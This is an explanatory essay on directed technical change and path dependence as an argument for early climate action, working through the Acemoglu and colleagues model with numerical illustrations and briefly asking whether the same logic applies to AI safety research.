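# Directed technical change and path dependence as a case for early climate action, and whether the same logic holds for AI safety research

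## What does it mean that innovation builds on past innovation?

Directed technical change is the economic theory that prices, market size, policy and existing knowledge determine which technologies researchers improve. It addresses the direction of research rather than the amount, such as why a country's engineers work on coal boilers instead of solar cells. Economists first used the theory to explain wages and have more recently applied it to climate change, where it supports an argument for acting early. As long as most energy research goes into fossil fuels, their technological lead over clean energy grows, and the eventual switch takes longer and costs more.

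An engineer at a car company has a year and a fixed budget to improve either the combustion engine or the battery. If she works on the engine, she can draw on a century of designs, test results, tools and experienced colleagues. Economists call this a knowledge stock, meaning the accumulated result of past research in a field, on which new research builds. The knowledge stock for batteries is smaller. If the company earns $95 million a year from petrol cars and $5 million from electric ones, and a year's work would make either product 2 percent more valuable, the engine project would bring in $1.9 million and the battery project $100,000, so she picks the engine. The next year, her successor starts with a better engine and the same battery, so the choice favors the engine slightly more.

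This is path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices, here because past research makes more research of the same kind profitable. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) gives the same intuition for electricity: a better part for a fossil-fuel power plant has a much larger market than a better part for a solar panel. This can happen without anyone being irrational or attached to petrol. The numbers are based on the assumption that a 2 percent gain is equally easy to find in both technologies, but a real engineer might well find it easier in the younger one.

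A technology is dirty if using it emits greenhouse gases and clean if it doesn't. The line between the two is partly a convention. In *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, a lecture on this literature, Hémous (2024) describes a patent study of the car industry that counts electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and fossil-fuel engines as dirty, although most hybrids still burn petrol. The technology gap is the productivity of dirty technology divided by that of clean technology.

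The engineer's private calculation leaves out knowledge spillovers, the benefits that research gives to people or fields that did not pay for it. If she improved the battery, rivals would read the patent, colleagues would take the know-how to other firms, and in ten years a student would start from her design instead of the old one. In the notation of Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a successful innovation raises a technology from A to (1 + γ)A, and every later innovator starts at (1 + γ)A. Engine research spills over too, but if the world is going to stop using petrol, most of an engine improvement's value comes in the next few years, while its maker can still collect it. Much of a battery improvement's value comes from later batteries that other people will design and sell.

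Governments can change her choice with a carbon tax, a charge on emissions or dirty production. The tax makes petrol cars more expensive to run, so fewer people buy them and the $95 million shrinks. Governments can also offer a research subsidy, public money that raises the private return to one kind of research. The subsidy pays the company for some of the benefit its battery work gives to others. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous conclude that the best policy uses both, because even a tax that correctly prices the damage from emissions does not pay anyone for the spillovers.

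How far a tax shifts the market depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how easily clean inputs replace dirty ones. It is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of clean to dirty use rises when dirty inputs become 1 percent more expensive relative to clean ones. If dirty energy becomes 10 percent more expensive and ε = 3, the ratio of clean to dirty energy rises by about 33 percent, and the share of spending that goes to clean energy rises. With ε = 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 5 percent, and buyers spend a larger share of their money on dirty energy because they can't easily do without it. Inputs are substitutes when ε is above 1, like petrol cars and electric cars, and complements when it is below 1, like a car and its fuel.

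The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare. At 1 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 61 percent of the same benefit today. At 3 percent it counts for 23 percent. The costs of redirecting research come early and most of the gains come late, so a small change in ρ can tip the calculation. (Discount rates on money are usually higher than ρ, because an extra dollar matters less to people who are richer.)

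### From Hicks to directed technical change

The idea that research follows prices is much older than climate economics. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, traces it to John Hicks, who wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", aimed at saving whatever has become expensive. If wages rise, for example, inventors look for ways to use less labour. According to Flatau, in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, the same book introduced the elasticity of substitution.

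In the 1960s Charles Kennedy and others turned the remark into models of induced innovation. In these models, a firm that makes faster progress in saving labour must accept slower progress in saving the other input. As Acemoglu recounts, the modellers assumed that firms choose the fastest immediate cut in costs rather than the highest profits over time, which is hard to justify. They also lacked a workable account of who pays for research and how they earn the money back. Growth theorists supplied one around 1990 by modelling inventors as having a monopoly on what they invent.

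In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that technical progress is local, meaning that research on one technique improves that technique and perhaps similar ones, but does little for the rest. Economists of the time mostly treated technical progress as a rise in productivity for every method of production at once. If progress is local, a century of work on engines could leave batteries roughly as they were.

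The concept of path dependence came from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard, which Christopher Sholes rearranged on his early machines so that the typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 machines with the resulting layout, and by the mid-1890s other mechanisms were removing the engineering reason for it. But by then typists had learned touch typing on QWERTY. Manufacturers adopted the layout because keyboards were cheap to change and typists' habits were hard to change.

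It is doubtful that this did much harm. Puffert's encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, reviews the objections of the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who found the experiments in favour of the rival Dvorak keyboard dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. David himself called his story illustrative and said it did not establish how much of the world works this way.

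W. Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one of his examples, which Puffert reproduces, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and 3 for B. The first adopter sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A still has the higher payoff and B never gets the adoptions that would improve it. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if people had adopted it instead.

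Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. That works if the owner can collect the later gains. When knowledge spills over, other people get much of the gains, so the reply is weaker for battery research than for a patented gadget.

In Arthur's example a technology improves because people adopt it, whereas in directed technical change it improves because somebody pays for research, guided by what they expect to earn. Acemoglu (1998) applied this idea to American wages in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*. The share of college graduates in the labour force rose quickly in the 1970s. In the model, such a rise at first reduces graduates' wage advantage. But it also enlarges the market for machines that graduates use, so inventors turn to making them and the wage advantage recovers, possibly to a higher level than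 before.

Hicks had written about the effect of prices on research, and Acemoglu added the effect of market size. High prices draw research towards scarce inputs, while large markets draw it towards plentiful ones. Acemoglu worked out the general case in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), where the stronger effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. When they can replace each other easily enough, market size has the stronger effect.

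The same framework contains a compact statement of what it means for research to build on research. Here it is with batteries (B) and engines (E) in place of Acemoglu's original inputs, where S is the number of battery researchers and η their productivity:

new battery knowledge = η × B^((1+δ)/2) × E^((1−δ)/2) × S

The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a field depends on its own past research. Suppose the knowledge stocks are 100 for engines and 25 for batteries, and researchers in both fields have the same productivity, η. At δ = 1, each field draws only on its own stock, so a researcher who chooses engines adds four times as much knowledge as one who chooses batteries (100η against 25η). At δ = 0, each field draws equally on both stocks, and a researcher adds 50η in either. Past choices of field therefore matter less when more knowledge crosses between fields.

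In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous put clean and dirty inputs into a model of this family.

### Why waiting looked cheap

Until then, climate economists had mostly modeled technology differently. The best-known model is DICE, which William Nordhaus built to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In its standard form, technology improves at a set pace regardless of what anyone does. As Grubb (2024) explains, low-carbon technologies then get cheaper over time while climate damage accumulates, so the best level of spending starts small and rises steadily.

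How much a government gains by waiting to cut emissions depends on why the price of cutting them falls. Suppose a given cut costs $100 today and the price falls by 3 percent a year on its own. In ten years the same cut costs $74, so a government that waits saves $26 and earns interest in the meantime. Now suppose the price falls only through battery research, and people do hardly any of it without a tax or subsidy. After ten years of waiting, the cut still costs close to $100. Combustion engines have also improved, so drivers give up more when they switch to electric cars.

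The case for starting emissions cuts late had serious backing in the 1990s. *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases*, a 1997 technical paper by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), compared routes to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide. Some departed from business as usual early. Others, which Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds had proposed, followed business as usual for longer and then cut emissions more sharply. For a ceiling of 550 parts per million, the late route allowed 990 billion tonnes of carbon emissions between 1991 and 2100, against 870 billion for the early one, because oceans and plants have longer to absorb carbon that people emit sooner. The IPCC listed the prospects for technical progress among the factors that determine which route is cheaper, along with the discount rate, the carbon budget and the treatment of existing equipment.

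Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures*, repeated the exercise with an energy model at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. They found a largely similar emissions path but drew a different conclusion about what to do. Because they assumed that technical change results from effort, they argued that making later cuts cheap would require more research and demonstration projects now, though not necessarily drastic emissions cuts.

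Policy-driven progress does not by itself mean that emissions should fall sooner. The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* reports a study by Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai in which progress through research makes it preferable to leave more of the emissions cuts until later. Learning by doing, in which producing and installing a technology lowers its cost, is a separate channel and can favour early deployment. If progress depends on policy, though, we can't assume that clean technology will improve without it.

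### Knowledge, equipment and carbon

Delay can raise the cost of dealing with climate change through the direction of research, long-lived equipment, and the build-up of carbon in the air. People often treat these as one effect, but they behave differently.

A coal plant that opens this year may run for decades, and replacing it early is expensive. That is a reason to be patient with existing plants, but to act quickly before new ones are built. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. Railway gauge is his example of a deeper form. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he happened to know, and over half of the world's railway routes have that gauge today, although none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. Knowledge is more like the gauge than the track.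 If every petrol car were scrapped tomorrow, the engine designs would survive, and batteries would be no better than before.

Delaying emissions cuts would do harm even if technology never changed. A ceiling on carbon concentrations roughly fixes the total that people may still emit, and each year of emissions uses up part of it. A late start also brings more warming along the way. In the IPCC projections, the late route to 550 parts per million was warmer until around 2050 than the standard route to 750.

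If a subsidy moved every energy researcher into clean technology tomorrow, the technology gap would stop widening, but the existing power plants and the carbon already emitted would remain. The total cost of climate delay includes the effects of all three, so nobody can infer the strength of path dependence in research from that figure alone.

Safety research, which makes AI systems reliable and controllable, may build on itself as battery research does. If so, a late start would leave it further behind capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. But AI systems may change so quickly that early safety work goes out of date, in which case researchers should leave much of it until later.

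## Why does delay raise the cost of switching to clean technology?

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) extends the engineer's choice between engine and battery to a whole economy. If dirty technology starts far enough ahead, all research goes into it until a government intervenes. Waiting widens the technology gap, so the eventual switch takes longer and needs a larger subsidy.

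In this illustration, clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, so the technology gap is 2. Whichever sector gets the research improves by 2 percent a year. The elasticity of substitution, ε, is 3, and α, the share of income spent on machines, is 1/3. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same growth rate and α in their numerical example, and 3 is the lower of their two values for ε. The gap of 2 is just a round number, and the periods last one year instead of their five, so the results show how the mechanism works but are not estimates for the real energy system.

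### How profits direct research

The economy makes one final good from a clean input and a dirty input, which we can think of as two kinds of energy. Firms produce each input with workers and machines. At the start of a period, each scientist picks a sector and gets one of its machines at random. With probability η she succeeds, which multiplies the machine's quality by 1 + γ and gives her a patent for one period. Averaged over all the machines in a sector, productivity A follows the paper's equation (11):

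A (this period) = (1 + γ × η × s) × A (last period)

Here s is the share of all scientists who chose that sector. Acemoglu and colleagues set γ to 1 and η to 0.02 a year, so a success doubles a machine's quality. A sector with all the scientists therefore improves by 2 percent a year, and a sector with none does not improve.

This is the δ = 1 case of Acemoglu's earlier formula, in which each sector builds only on its own past research.

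A scientist goes where she expects the higher profit, Π. Writing c for clean and d for dirty, the ratio of expected profits is equation (17):

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The p's are the prices of the two inputs, the L's are the numbers of workers who make them, and the A's are last period's productivities. The first factor is 1 if research is equally hard in both sectors. The other three are the price effect, the market size effect and the direct productivity effect.

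The direct productivity effect favours dirty research, because a scientist who improves a machine by a given percentage ends up with a better machine if she started from a better one. In the illustration, this effect is a factor of 0.5.

The price effect favours clean research. An input made with worse machines costs more, and its high price makes improvements to those machines more valuable. The price ratio is (Ad/Ac)^(1−α), which is 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Raising that to the power 1/(1−α), which is 1.5, gives 2. So the price effect doubles the relative return to clean research, the productivity effect halves it, and they cancel out. (They cancel for any technology gap, apart from a small correction for progress within the period.)

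The remaining factor is market size. Because the clean input costs 59 percent more and ε is 3, buyers buy only 1.59^(−3), or about a quarter, as much of it as of the dirty input. After accounting for the labour each input needs, the ratio of clean to dirty workers is (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)), which is 0.5^(4/3), or 0.40. Clean research therefore earns about 40 cents for every dollar that dirty research earns.

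Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain this result more simply by noting that profits from research are proportional to a sector's sales. Clean producers charge 1.59 times as much as dirty producers and sell a quarter of the quantity, so their sales are 1.59 × 0.25 = 0.40 times dirty sales. If ε were 0.5, buyers would still take 79 percent as much of the clean input as of the dirty one, clean sales would be 26 percent higher than dirty sales, and research would go to the less advanced sector. The dividing line is ε = 1, where the higher price and lower quantity offset each other exactly. Above 1, the more advanced sector has larger sales and attracts the research.

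Substituting the price and labour ratios into (17) gives the reduced form, equation (18), which depends only on technology and on where the scientists are. It is easier to read with k for (1−α)(ε−1), which the paper writes as −φ:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × ((1 + γηc × sc)/(1 + γηd × sd))^(k−1) × (Ac/Ad)^k

When ε is above 1, k is positive, so clean research becomes less profitable relative to dirty research as clean technology falls further behind. The middle factor adjusts for the progress scientists make during the current period and is close to 1. In the illustration, k is 4/3. If every scientist works on dirty technology, the middle factor is (1/1.02)^(1/3), or 0.993, and the exact profit ratio is 0.993 × 0.397 = 0.394.

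### What happens without a policy

When clean research earns 39 cents for every dollar that dirty research earns, every scientist chooses dirty research. A year later, the technology gap has widened to 2.04 and clean research earns 38 cents. After ten years, it earns 30 cents. Clean technology has not changed in that time, but its market has shrunk because dirty technology has improved.

Proposition 1 of the paper generalizes this. If ε is above 1 and clean technology starts sufficiently far behind, then without intervention all research goes to the dirty sector forever, and the production of dirty inputs eventually grows as fast as dirty productivity. With the illustration's other numbers, a lag of only half a percent would be enough, because scientists in the model are identical and can change fields freely, so they all move to the more profitable sector even when the difference in profit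 is tiny.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove, in Proposition 2, that this path always ends in an environmental disaster. In their model, environmental quality has a natural maximum. Dirty production reduces it and nature restores it by a fixed percentage each period, but if it reaches zero it never recovers. Because quality can't exceed its maximum, a large enough amount of dirty production would destroy it within a single period. Dirty production grows without limit, so it eventually reaches that amount. The proposition doesn't give a date. In their numerical example, they define the disaster as 6°C of warming.

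The result also doesn't account for fossil fuels running short. When Acemoglu and colleagues add an exhaustible resource whose extraction cost rises as it runs down, the rising cost shrinks the market for dirty technology and can shift research to clean technology without any policy. They consider this less relevant for coal, which will remain plentiful for a long time.

### When a temporary subsidy is enough

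Suppose the government tops up the profits of successful clean innovators by a proportion q. To bring every scientist over from dirty research, the subsidy has to make up for the whole difference in profits:

1 + q > (ηd/ηc) × (1 + γηd)^(k−1) × (Ad/Ac)^k

In the illustration, the right-hand side is 1.02^(1/3) × 2^(4/3) = 1.007 × 2.520 = 2.54. The subsidy must therefore be about 154 percent, or $1.54 on top of each dollar of profit from clean innovation. This rate is high, but it does not show how much the subsidy would cost the public budget.

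Once the subsidy is in place, clean technology improves by 2 percent a year and dirty technology stands still. The gap closes after ln(2)/ln(1.02) = 0.693/0.0198 = 35 years. As the market for clean inputs grows, scientists need less extra money to stay in clean research, so the required subsidy falls to about 50 percent after 20 years and to less than 1 percent after 35. After 36 years, clean technology has a small lead and the government can end the subsidy.

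The subsidy can end once clean technology is ahead because, in equation (18), research is more profitable in the sector with the more advanced technology. When clean machines are better, clean inputs are cheaper and have the larger market, so a scientist who cares only about profit chooses to improve clean machines. The same incentive kept research in the dirty sector while dirty technology was ahead.

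When ε is above (2−α)/(1−α), which is 2.5 when α is 1/3, clean research becomes more profitable as more scientists do it. For some subsidies, there is then one equilibrium in which everyone does clean research and another in which everyone does dirty research. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that the model does not determine which of them occurs, so the required subsidy is a range. In the illustration the range runs from 150 percent, which keeps scientists in clean research once they are all there, to 154 percent, which attracts the first one to move. Wiskich finds that the choice between the lower and upper bounds makes no material difference when ε is 3. When ε is 10 and the discount rate is high, the initial subsidy is about 25 percent larger under Wiskich's upper bound than under the lower one.

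Moving research to clean technology does not by itself prevent a disaster, because dirty production causes the damage and people may keep using dirty machines that nobody is improving. After the switch, dirty production grows or shrinks in the long run at the same rate as Ac^(α−k). It stops growing if k is at least α, or equivalently if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α = 1/3. Acemoglu and colleagues call inputs that meet this condition strong substitutes, and inputs with ε between 1 and 1/(1−α) weak substitutes.

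Under Proposition 3, a temporary research subsidy prevents a disaster if the inputs are strong substitutes and the environment starts in good enough condition, but no temporary subsidy can if the inputs are weak substitutes. At ε = 3, the exponent α − k is −1, so dirty production eventually falls by about 2 percent a year. At ε = 1.2, the exponent is 0.2, and dirty production keeps growing by 0.4 percent a year even though dirty machines never improve. Better clean machines make the whole economy more productive, and some of the extra output goes into building more machines for the dirty sector. When the inputs are weak substitutes, this outweighs the movement of workers into clean production.

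The condition about the initial state of the environment matters because dirty production can decline slowly. In the illustration, it falls by only 24 percent during the 35 years of catching up. If a government relied on the research subsidy alone, the environment would have to withstand the emissions from those years. A carbon tax would reduce dirty production sooner.

Temporary policy also works only if clean technology can replace dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a variant of their model in which research can either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less, roughly as a chimney filter does. Research into cutting pollution never becomes more profitable, however far it advances. The subsidy therefore has to be permanent, and it lowers long-run growth because it draws scientists away from raising productivity.

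### Ten years of delay

If the government in the illustration waits ten years, dirty technology improves by 2 percent a year and the technology gap grows from 2 to 2 × 1.02^10 = 2.438. The required subsidy is then 1.007 × 2.438^(4/3) − 1 = 1.007 × 3.281 − 1, or about 230 percent. Catching up takes ln(2.438)/ln(1.02) = 0.891/0.0198 = 45 years.

Without the delay, clean technology would have reached parity in year 35. After a ten-year wait, it needs 45 years to catch up and reaches parity in year 55. Each year of delay postpones parity by two years, because the gap widens during that year and closing the extra gap takes another.

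When scientists move from the more productive dirty sector to the clean one, output grows more slowly for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown with T, the number of periods the economy needs, with all research in the clean sector, to reach the output it would have reached in one period with all research in the dirty sector.

The formula for T follows from output, which in this model is (Ac^k + Ad^k)^(1/k). One period of dirty research multiplies Ad^k by (1 + γηd)^k. T periods of clean research multiply Ac^k by (1 + γηc)^(kT). Setting the two resulting outputs equal and solving for T gives equation (20), where the result is rounded up to a whole number of periods:

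T = ln(1 + ((1 + γηd)^k − 1) × (Ad/Ac)^k) / (k × ln(1 + γηc))

With a gap of 2, the numerator is ln(1 + 0.02676 × 2.520) = 0.0652 and the denominator is 4/3 × 0.0198 = 0.0264. The ratio is 2.47, so T rounds up to 3 years. After ten years of delay, the numerator is ln(1 + 0.02676 × 3.281) = 0.0841. Dividing by the same denominator gives 3.19, so T rounds up to 4 years. T is longer after the delay because the clean sector then makes up a smaller part of the economy, so improving it does less for total output. Output grows by 0.57 percent instead of 1.43 percent in the first year of an immediate switch, and by 0.47 percent instead of 1.53 percent in the first year of a delayed switch.

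| Illustration (ε = 3, α = 1/3, 2% growth) | Switch now | Switch after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap at the switch | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Subsidy needed at the switch | 154% | 230% |
| Years of catching up | 35 | 45 |
| Year of parity, counted from today | 35 | 55 |
| T | 3 years | 4 years |
| Dirty production in year 55 (today = 100) | 61 | 93 |

Corollary 1 generalises the pattern. As long as dirty technology is at least as advanced as clean, T never falls when the gap grows or when ε rises, and a wider gap adds more to T when ε is high. A higher ε can raise T, even though easy substitution helped in Proposition 3, because buyers mostly use the better input when clean and dirty are near-perfect substitutes. Improvements to the worse one then hardly matter until it overtakes. With the same gap of 2 and ε = 10, T would be 19 years, and ten years of delay would raise it to 28.

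That comparison holds the technology gap fixed, which can mislead. The gap can't be observed directly, so Acemoglu and colleagues infer it from world production of fossil and non-fossil energy, and a higher ε implies a smaller gap for the same quantities. In the illustration, buyers use a quarter as much of the clean input as of the dirty one. If ε were 10, a gap of 1.23 would explain that ratio. Clean technology would then catch up in about ten and a half years, and T would be 4 years, rising to 8 after a ten-year delay. Delay would still add more to T than at ε = 3, but the switch would be much quicker. For the same reason, the best subsidy in their numerical example is lower and shorter-lived at ε = 10 than at ε = 3.

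T measures only how long the economy takes to make up for one period of missed growth. Over the full output paths, leaving climate damage aside, an economy that waits ten years to switch produces more until year 45 than one that switches now, and less after that. In the long run its output is 18 percent lower, because its clean technology is permanently ten years behind. How much that later loss matters depends on the discount rate. Climate damage strengthens the case against waiting, since dirty production is higher in the economy that waits in every year after the two paths separate.

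### Three other answers

Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their conclusions with three positions, which they acknowledge oversimplifying. The "Nordhaus answer" is that limited and gradual intervention is enough and should reduce long-run growth only modestly. The "Stern answer", named after the economist Nicholas Stern, is that intervention must be extensive, immediate and permanent, even at significant economic cost. The "Greenpeace answer" is that practically all growth has to end.

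"The Environment and Directed Technical Change" recommends immediate, decisive, but temporary intervention when clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes. This is as urgent as Stern's answer but more optimistic than Nordhaus's about the long run, because market forces eventually make the policy unnecessary. The other positions follow when ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is lower. If the inputs are weak substitutes, intervention must be permanent, as in Stern's answer. If they are complements, the economy cannot grow without using more of the dirty input, which leads to the Greenpeace answer that growth must stop. On this account, part of the disagreement about climate policy comes from different views of how well clean technology can replace dirty technology.

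In this model, unlike the older ones, policy can change which technology scientists work on. To show this, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which scientists are split between the two sectors at random, so both technologies improve at the same rate, which is 1 percent a year with the illustration's numbers. Without intervention, a disaster would come later than in the main model because dirty technology would get only half of the research. But a subsidy could not redirect any scientists, and preventing the disaster would require a carbon tax that kept rising forever. Doing nothing is therefore more dangerous when research responds to profits, but a policy that changes profits also achieves more.

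A temporary policy can still last a very long time. When ε is 10, the best policy in the paper's numerical example moves 90 percent of input production to the clean sector within 30 years. When ε is 3 and the discount rate is 0.1 percent, research switches to clean technology immediately, but production takes more than 100 years to reach the same 90 percent share. With ε still at 3 but a discount rate of 1.5 percent, research does not switch until about year 50, and the carbon tax rises for more than 185 years before it starts to fall. Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that carbon leaves the real atmosphere more slowly than in their simple equation, which would make the tax last longer.

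Their most optimistic claim is that all this is possible with little or no loss of long-run growth. Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in a comment also titled *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, object that the model's own numerical results do not support this claim. The illustration suggests how both sides could be partly right. Output grows by an average of 0.8 percent a year during the 35 years of catching up, compared with 1.6 percent if research had stayed in the dirty sector and the climate had done no damage. Growth then climbs back towards 2 percent, so the long-run growth rate is intact. But the economy never makes up the lost growth, because it spent those 35 years bringing clean technology to the level dirty technology had already reached.

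## Which assumptions does the argument depend on?

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the case for an early, temporary subsidy from a model with strong assumptions. In the model, clean inputs easily replace dirty ones, each sector builds only on its own research, and scientists can switch fields freely. The main version also assumes that fuel never runs short and that there is only one country. Economists, including Acemoglu and colleagues, have since relaxed these assumptions. Some changes affect only the model's numerical results, while others remove the reason for an early subsidy.

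### Complements

Research earns more in the less advanced sector when ε is below 1, because buyers can't easily do without that sector's more expensive product. If ε were 0.5 in the earlier illustration, where the technology gap is 2, clean research would earn about $1.23 for every dollar that dirty research earns, so all the scientists would choose it without a subsidy. After about 30 years the gap would be nearly closed, and from then on the scientists would divide their time between the two sectors, each of which would improve by 1 percent a year.

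Delay does not widen the technology gap in this case, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. Suppose the two technologies start level and the government pays every scientist to do clean research for 20 years. Clean machines end up 49 percent better than dirty ones. But buyers still need the dirty input, which is now the more expensive of the two, so dirty research earns over 10 percent more than clean research, and scientists switch to it as soon as the subsidy stops. Twenty years later, dirty technology has almost caught up. Both technologies are then about 49 percent better than at the start, as they would have been after 40 years of 1 percent growth with no subsidy.

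The case for early research subsidies therefore needs ε to be above 1.

### How easily clean energy replaces fossil fuels

In their 2012 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues assume values of 3 and 10 for ε and say that estimating it for the whole economy is beyond the paper's scope. They reason that ε should be high because renewable energy, once people can store and transport it efficiently, provides the same services as fossil energy. It would be low, they say, if the clean alternative were to use less energy, for example by travelling less effectively.

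Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, used data on 26 countries from 1995 to 2009 to estimate the elasticity at about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. Both estimates are above 1.5, the threshold for strong substitutes when α = 1/3. However, they measure something narrower than the model's ε, because macroeconomic data don't separate clean production from dirty production. The electricity estimate is based on clean and dirty generating capacity. The estimate for other industries counts all purchased electricity as clean and fuel burned on site as dirty, so it describes something like a factory replacing a gas boiler with an electric one, even if a coal plant supplies the electricity.

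Other estimates are lower. Wiskich (2023) cites an elasticity of 1.6 between fossil fuels and renewable energy from Lanzi and Sue Wing (2011), and one of around 0.5 for electricity from Pelli (2012). Pelli's figure is partly a calibration because, as Papageorgiou and colleagues explain, deriving the other elasticities from an American one requires several added assumptions. Sousa (2025) estimates 0.50 from differences between American states' energy mixes in *The Aggregate Green Elasticity of Substitution*, which is unpublished.

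The table applies the values of ε above 1 to the illustration. In each row, buyers use four times as much of the dirty input as the clean one, so a lower ε implies a wider technology gap. The last column gives the long-run change in dirty production if all research is clean and there is no carbon tax.

| ε | Where the value comes from | Technology gap | Years to close it | Dirty production in the long run |
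|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acemoglu and colleagues, high assumption | 1.23 | 10.5 | falls 10.6% a year |
| 3 | Acemoglu and colleagues, low assumption; close to Papageorgiou and colleagues for other industries | 2.00 | 35 | falls 2.0% a year |
| 2 | Papageorgiou and colleagues, electricity | 2.83 | 53 | falls 0.7% a year |
| 1.6 | Lanzi and Sue Wing | 3.67 | 66 | falls 0.1% a year |

Waiting widens the gap in every row, so this part of the argument doesn't require a very high ε. The claim that a research subsidy can solve the problem depends more on ε. When ε is 1.6, the inputs still count as strong substitutes, but at the corresponding rate of decline dirty production would take more than 500 years to halve, so a carbon tax would have to bring about nearly all of the reduction.

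An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 fits the illustration badly. It implies that buyers would use a quarter as much clean energy as fossil energy only if clean energy cost 16 times as much, and that they would then spend four times as much on clean energy. No large energy market fits this pattern. But the problem may be the model rather than the estimate, because the model gives clean and fossil energy equal weight in production.

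The estimates may also differ because ε is not constant. Wiskich points to detailed models of electricity dispatch, in which long-run substitution is almost perfect as long as wind and solar supply less than about half of the electricity. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?*, a theoretical paper from ETH Zürich, lets ε interact with the share of clean inputs in the economy. If substitution becomes harder at high shares, a country could begin the switch easily but finish it much more slowly than a fixed ε of 3 would imply.

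Hourcade and colleagues, who raised the objection about growth in the previous section, also call the values chosen for ε and natural carbon absorption unrealistic, and report that more realistic values lead to very different results. In a later version, *Modelling the redirection of technical change* (2014), Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne also question the value for researchers' productivity and conclude that realistic values make the outlook even more pessimistic. They argue that a model with so little detail about the actual economy cannot show how to avoid that outcome.

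Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, responds to one criticism by arguing that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss at length how their results change with the parameters, and that they simulated the values they preferred rather than their critics'. That is a fair defence of how they presented their results, but it doesn't make 10 a likely value, since the estimates above go no higher than 3.

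Nowzohour simulates a government that overestimates ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. The government sets its policy for ε = 3 when the true value is lower, and the environment collapses. The carbon tax is too low to move buyers away from dirty inputs, and any scientists who switched to clean research return to dirty research by the time the subsidy no longer makes up for the weak sales of clean technology.

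### Knowledge that crosses between fields

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their main model that a better engine does not help battery researchers. They defend this by arguing that improvements in fossil fuel technology do not directly translate into innovations in renewable energy. There are probably exceptions. For example, offshore wind engineers may use what the oil industry learned about building at sea.

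In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues let each sector draw on the stocks of both clean and dirty knowledge. Their main results still hold, provided the elasticity of substitution between the two stocks is above 1 when clean technology is far ahead. That means an advanced clean sector must be able to keep improving without new dirty knowledge.

Acemoglu's earlier formula with the parameter δ does not meet this condition, because it multiplies the two stocks together. If δ is 0.5 and clean technology becomes 16 times as advanced as dirty technology, the same number of scientists improves clean technology by 1 percent a year instead of 2. Growth would keep slowing after the switch, since nobody would be adding to the dirty knowledge that clean research still uses.

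But sharing helps clean technology while it is behind. At δ = 0, where each field draws equally on both stocks, closing a gap of 2 takes about 30 years instead of 35. After a ten-year delay, it takes about 34 years instead of 45. Including the ten years of waiting, the delay postpones parity by about 15 years rather than 20.

Sharing also reduces the advantage of the more advanced sector. The direct productivity effect in the profit ratio becomes (Ac/Ad)^δ, and the relative return to clean research is roughly (Ac/Ad)^(k−1+δ), where k is (1−α)(ε−1) as before. When ε is 3, this exponent is positive even at δ = 0. Research still goes to dirty technology, but clean research earns 79 cents for every dollar of dirty research, compared with 40 cents without sharing. When ε is 2, the exponent turns negative once δ falls below 1/3, and research goes to the less advanced sector without any policy.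 With the elasticity that Papageorgiou and colleagues found for electricity, path dependence would therefore require knowledge to stay mostly within its own field. Patents give some evidence on whether it does.

### Patent life and crowded fields

A patent in the model lasts for one period, which is five years in the numerical example. An inventor ignores a high carbon tax that will arrive in 20 years because her patent will have expired by then. Nowzohour reports that Greaker and Heggedal (2012) gave patents an infinite life and found that the research subsidy became less important, because inventors could look ahead to future carbon taxes and start clean research on their own.

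Acemoglu and colleagues respond in another footnote that even a permanent patent pays an inventor only for her own invention, not for later ones that build on it. So there is still some reason for a subsidy. But if patents last longer, a credible promise of future carbon taxes can partly replace the early subsidies in the model.

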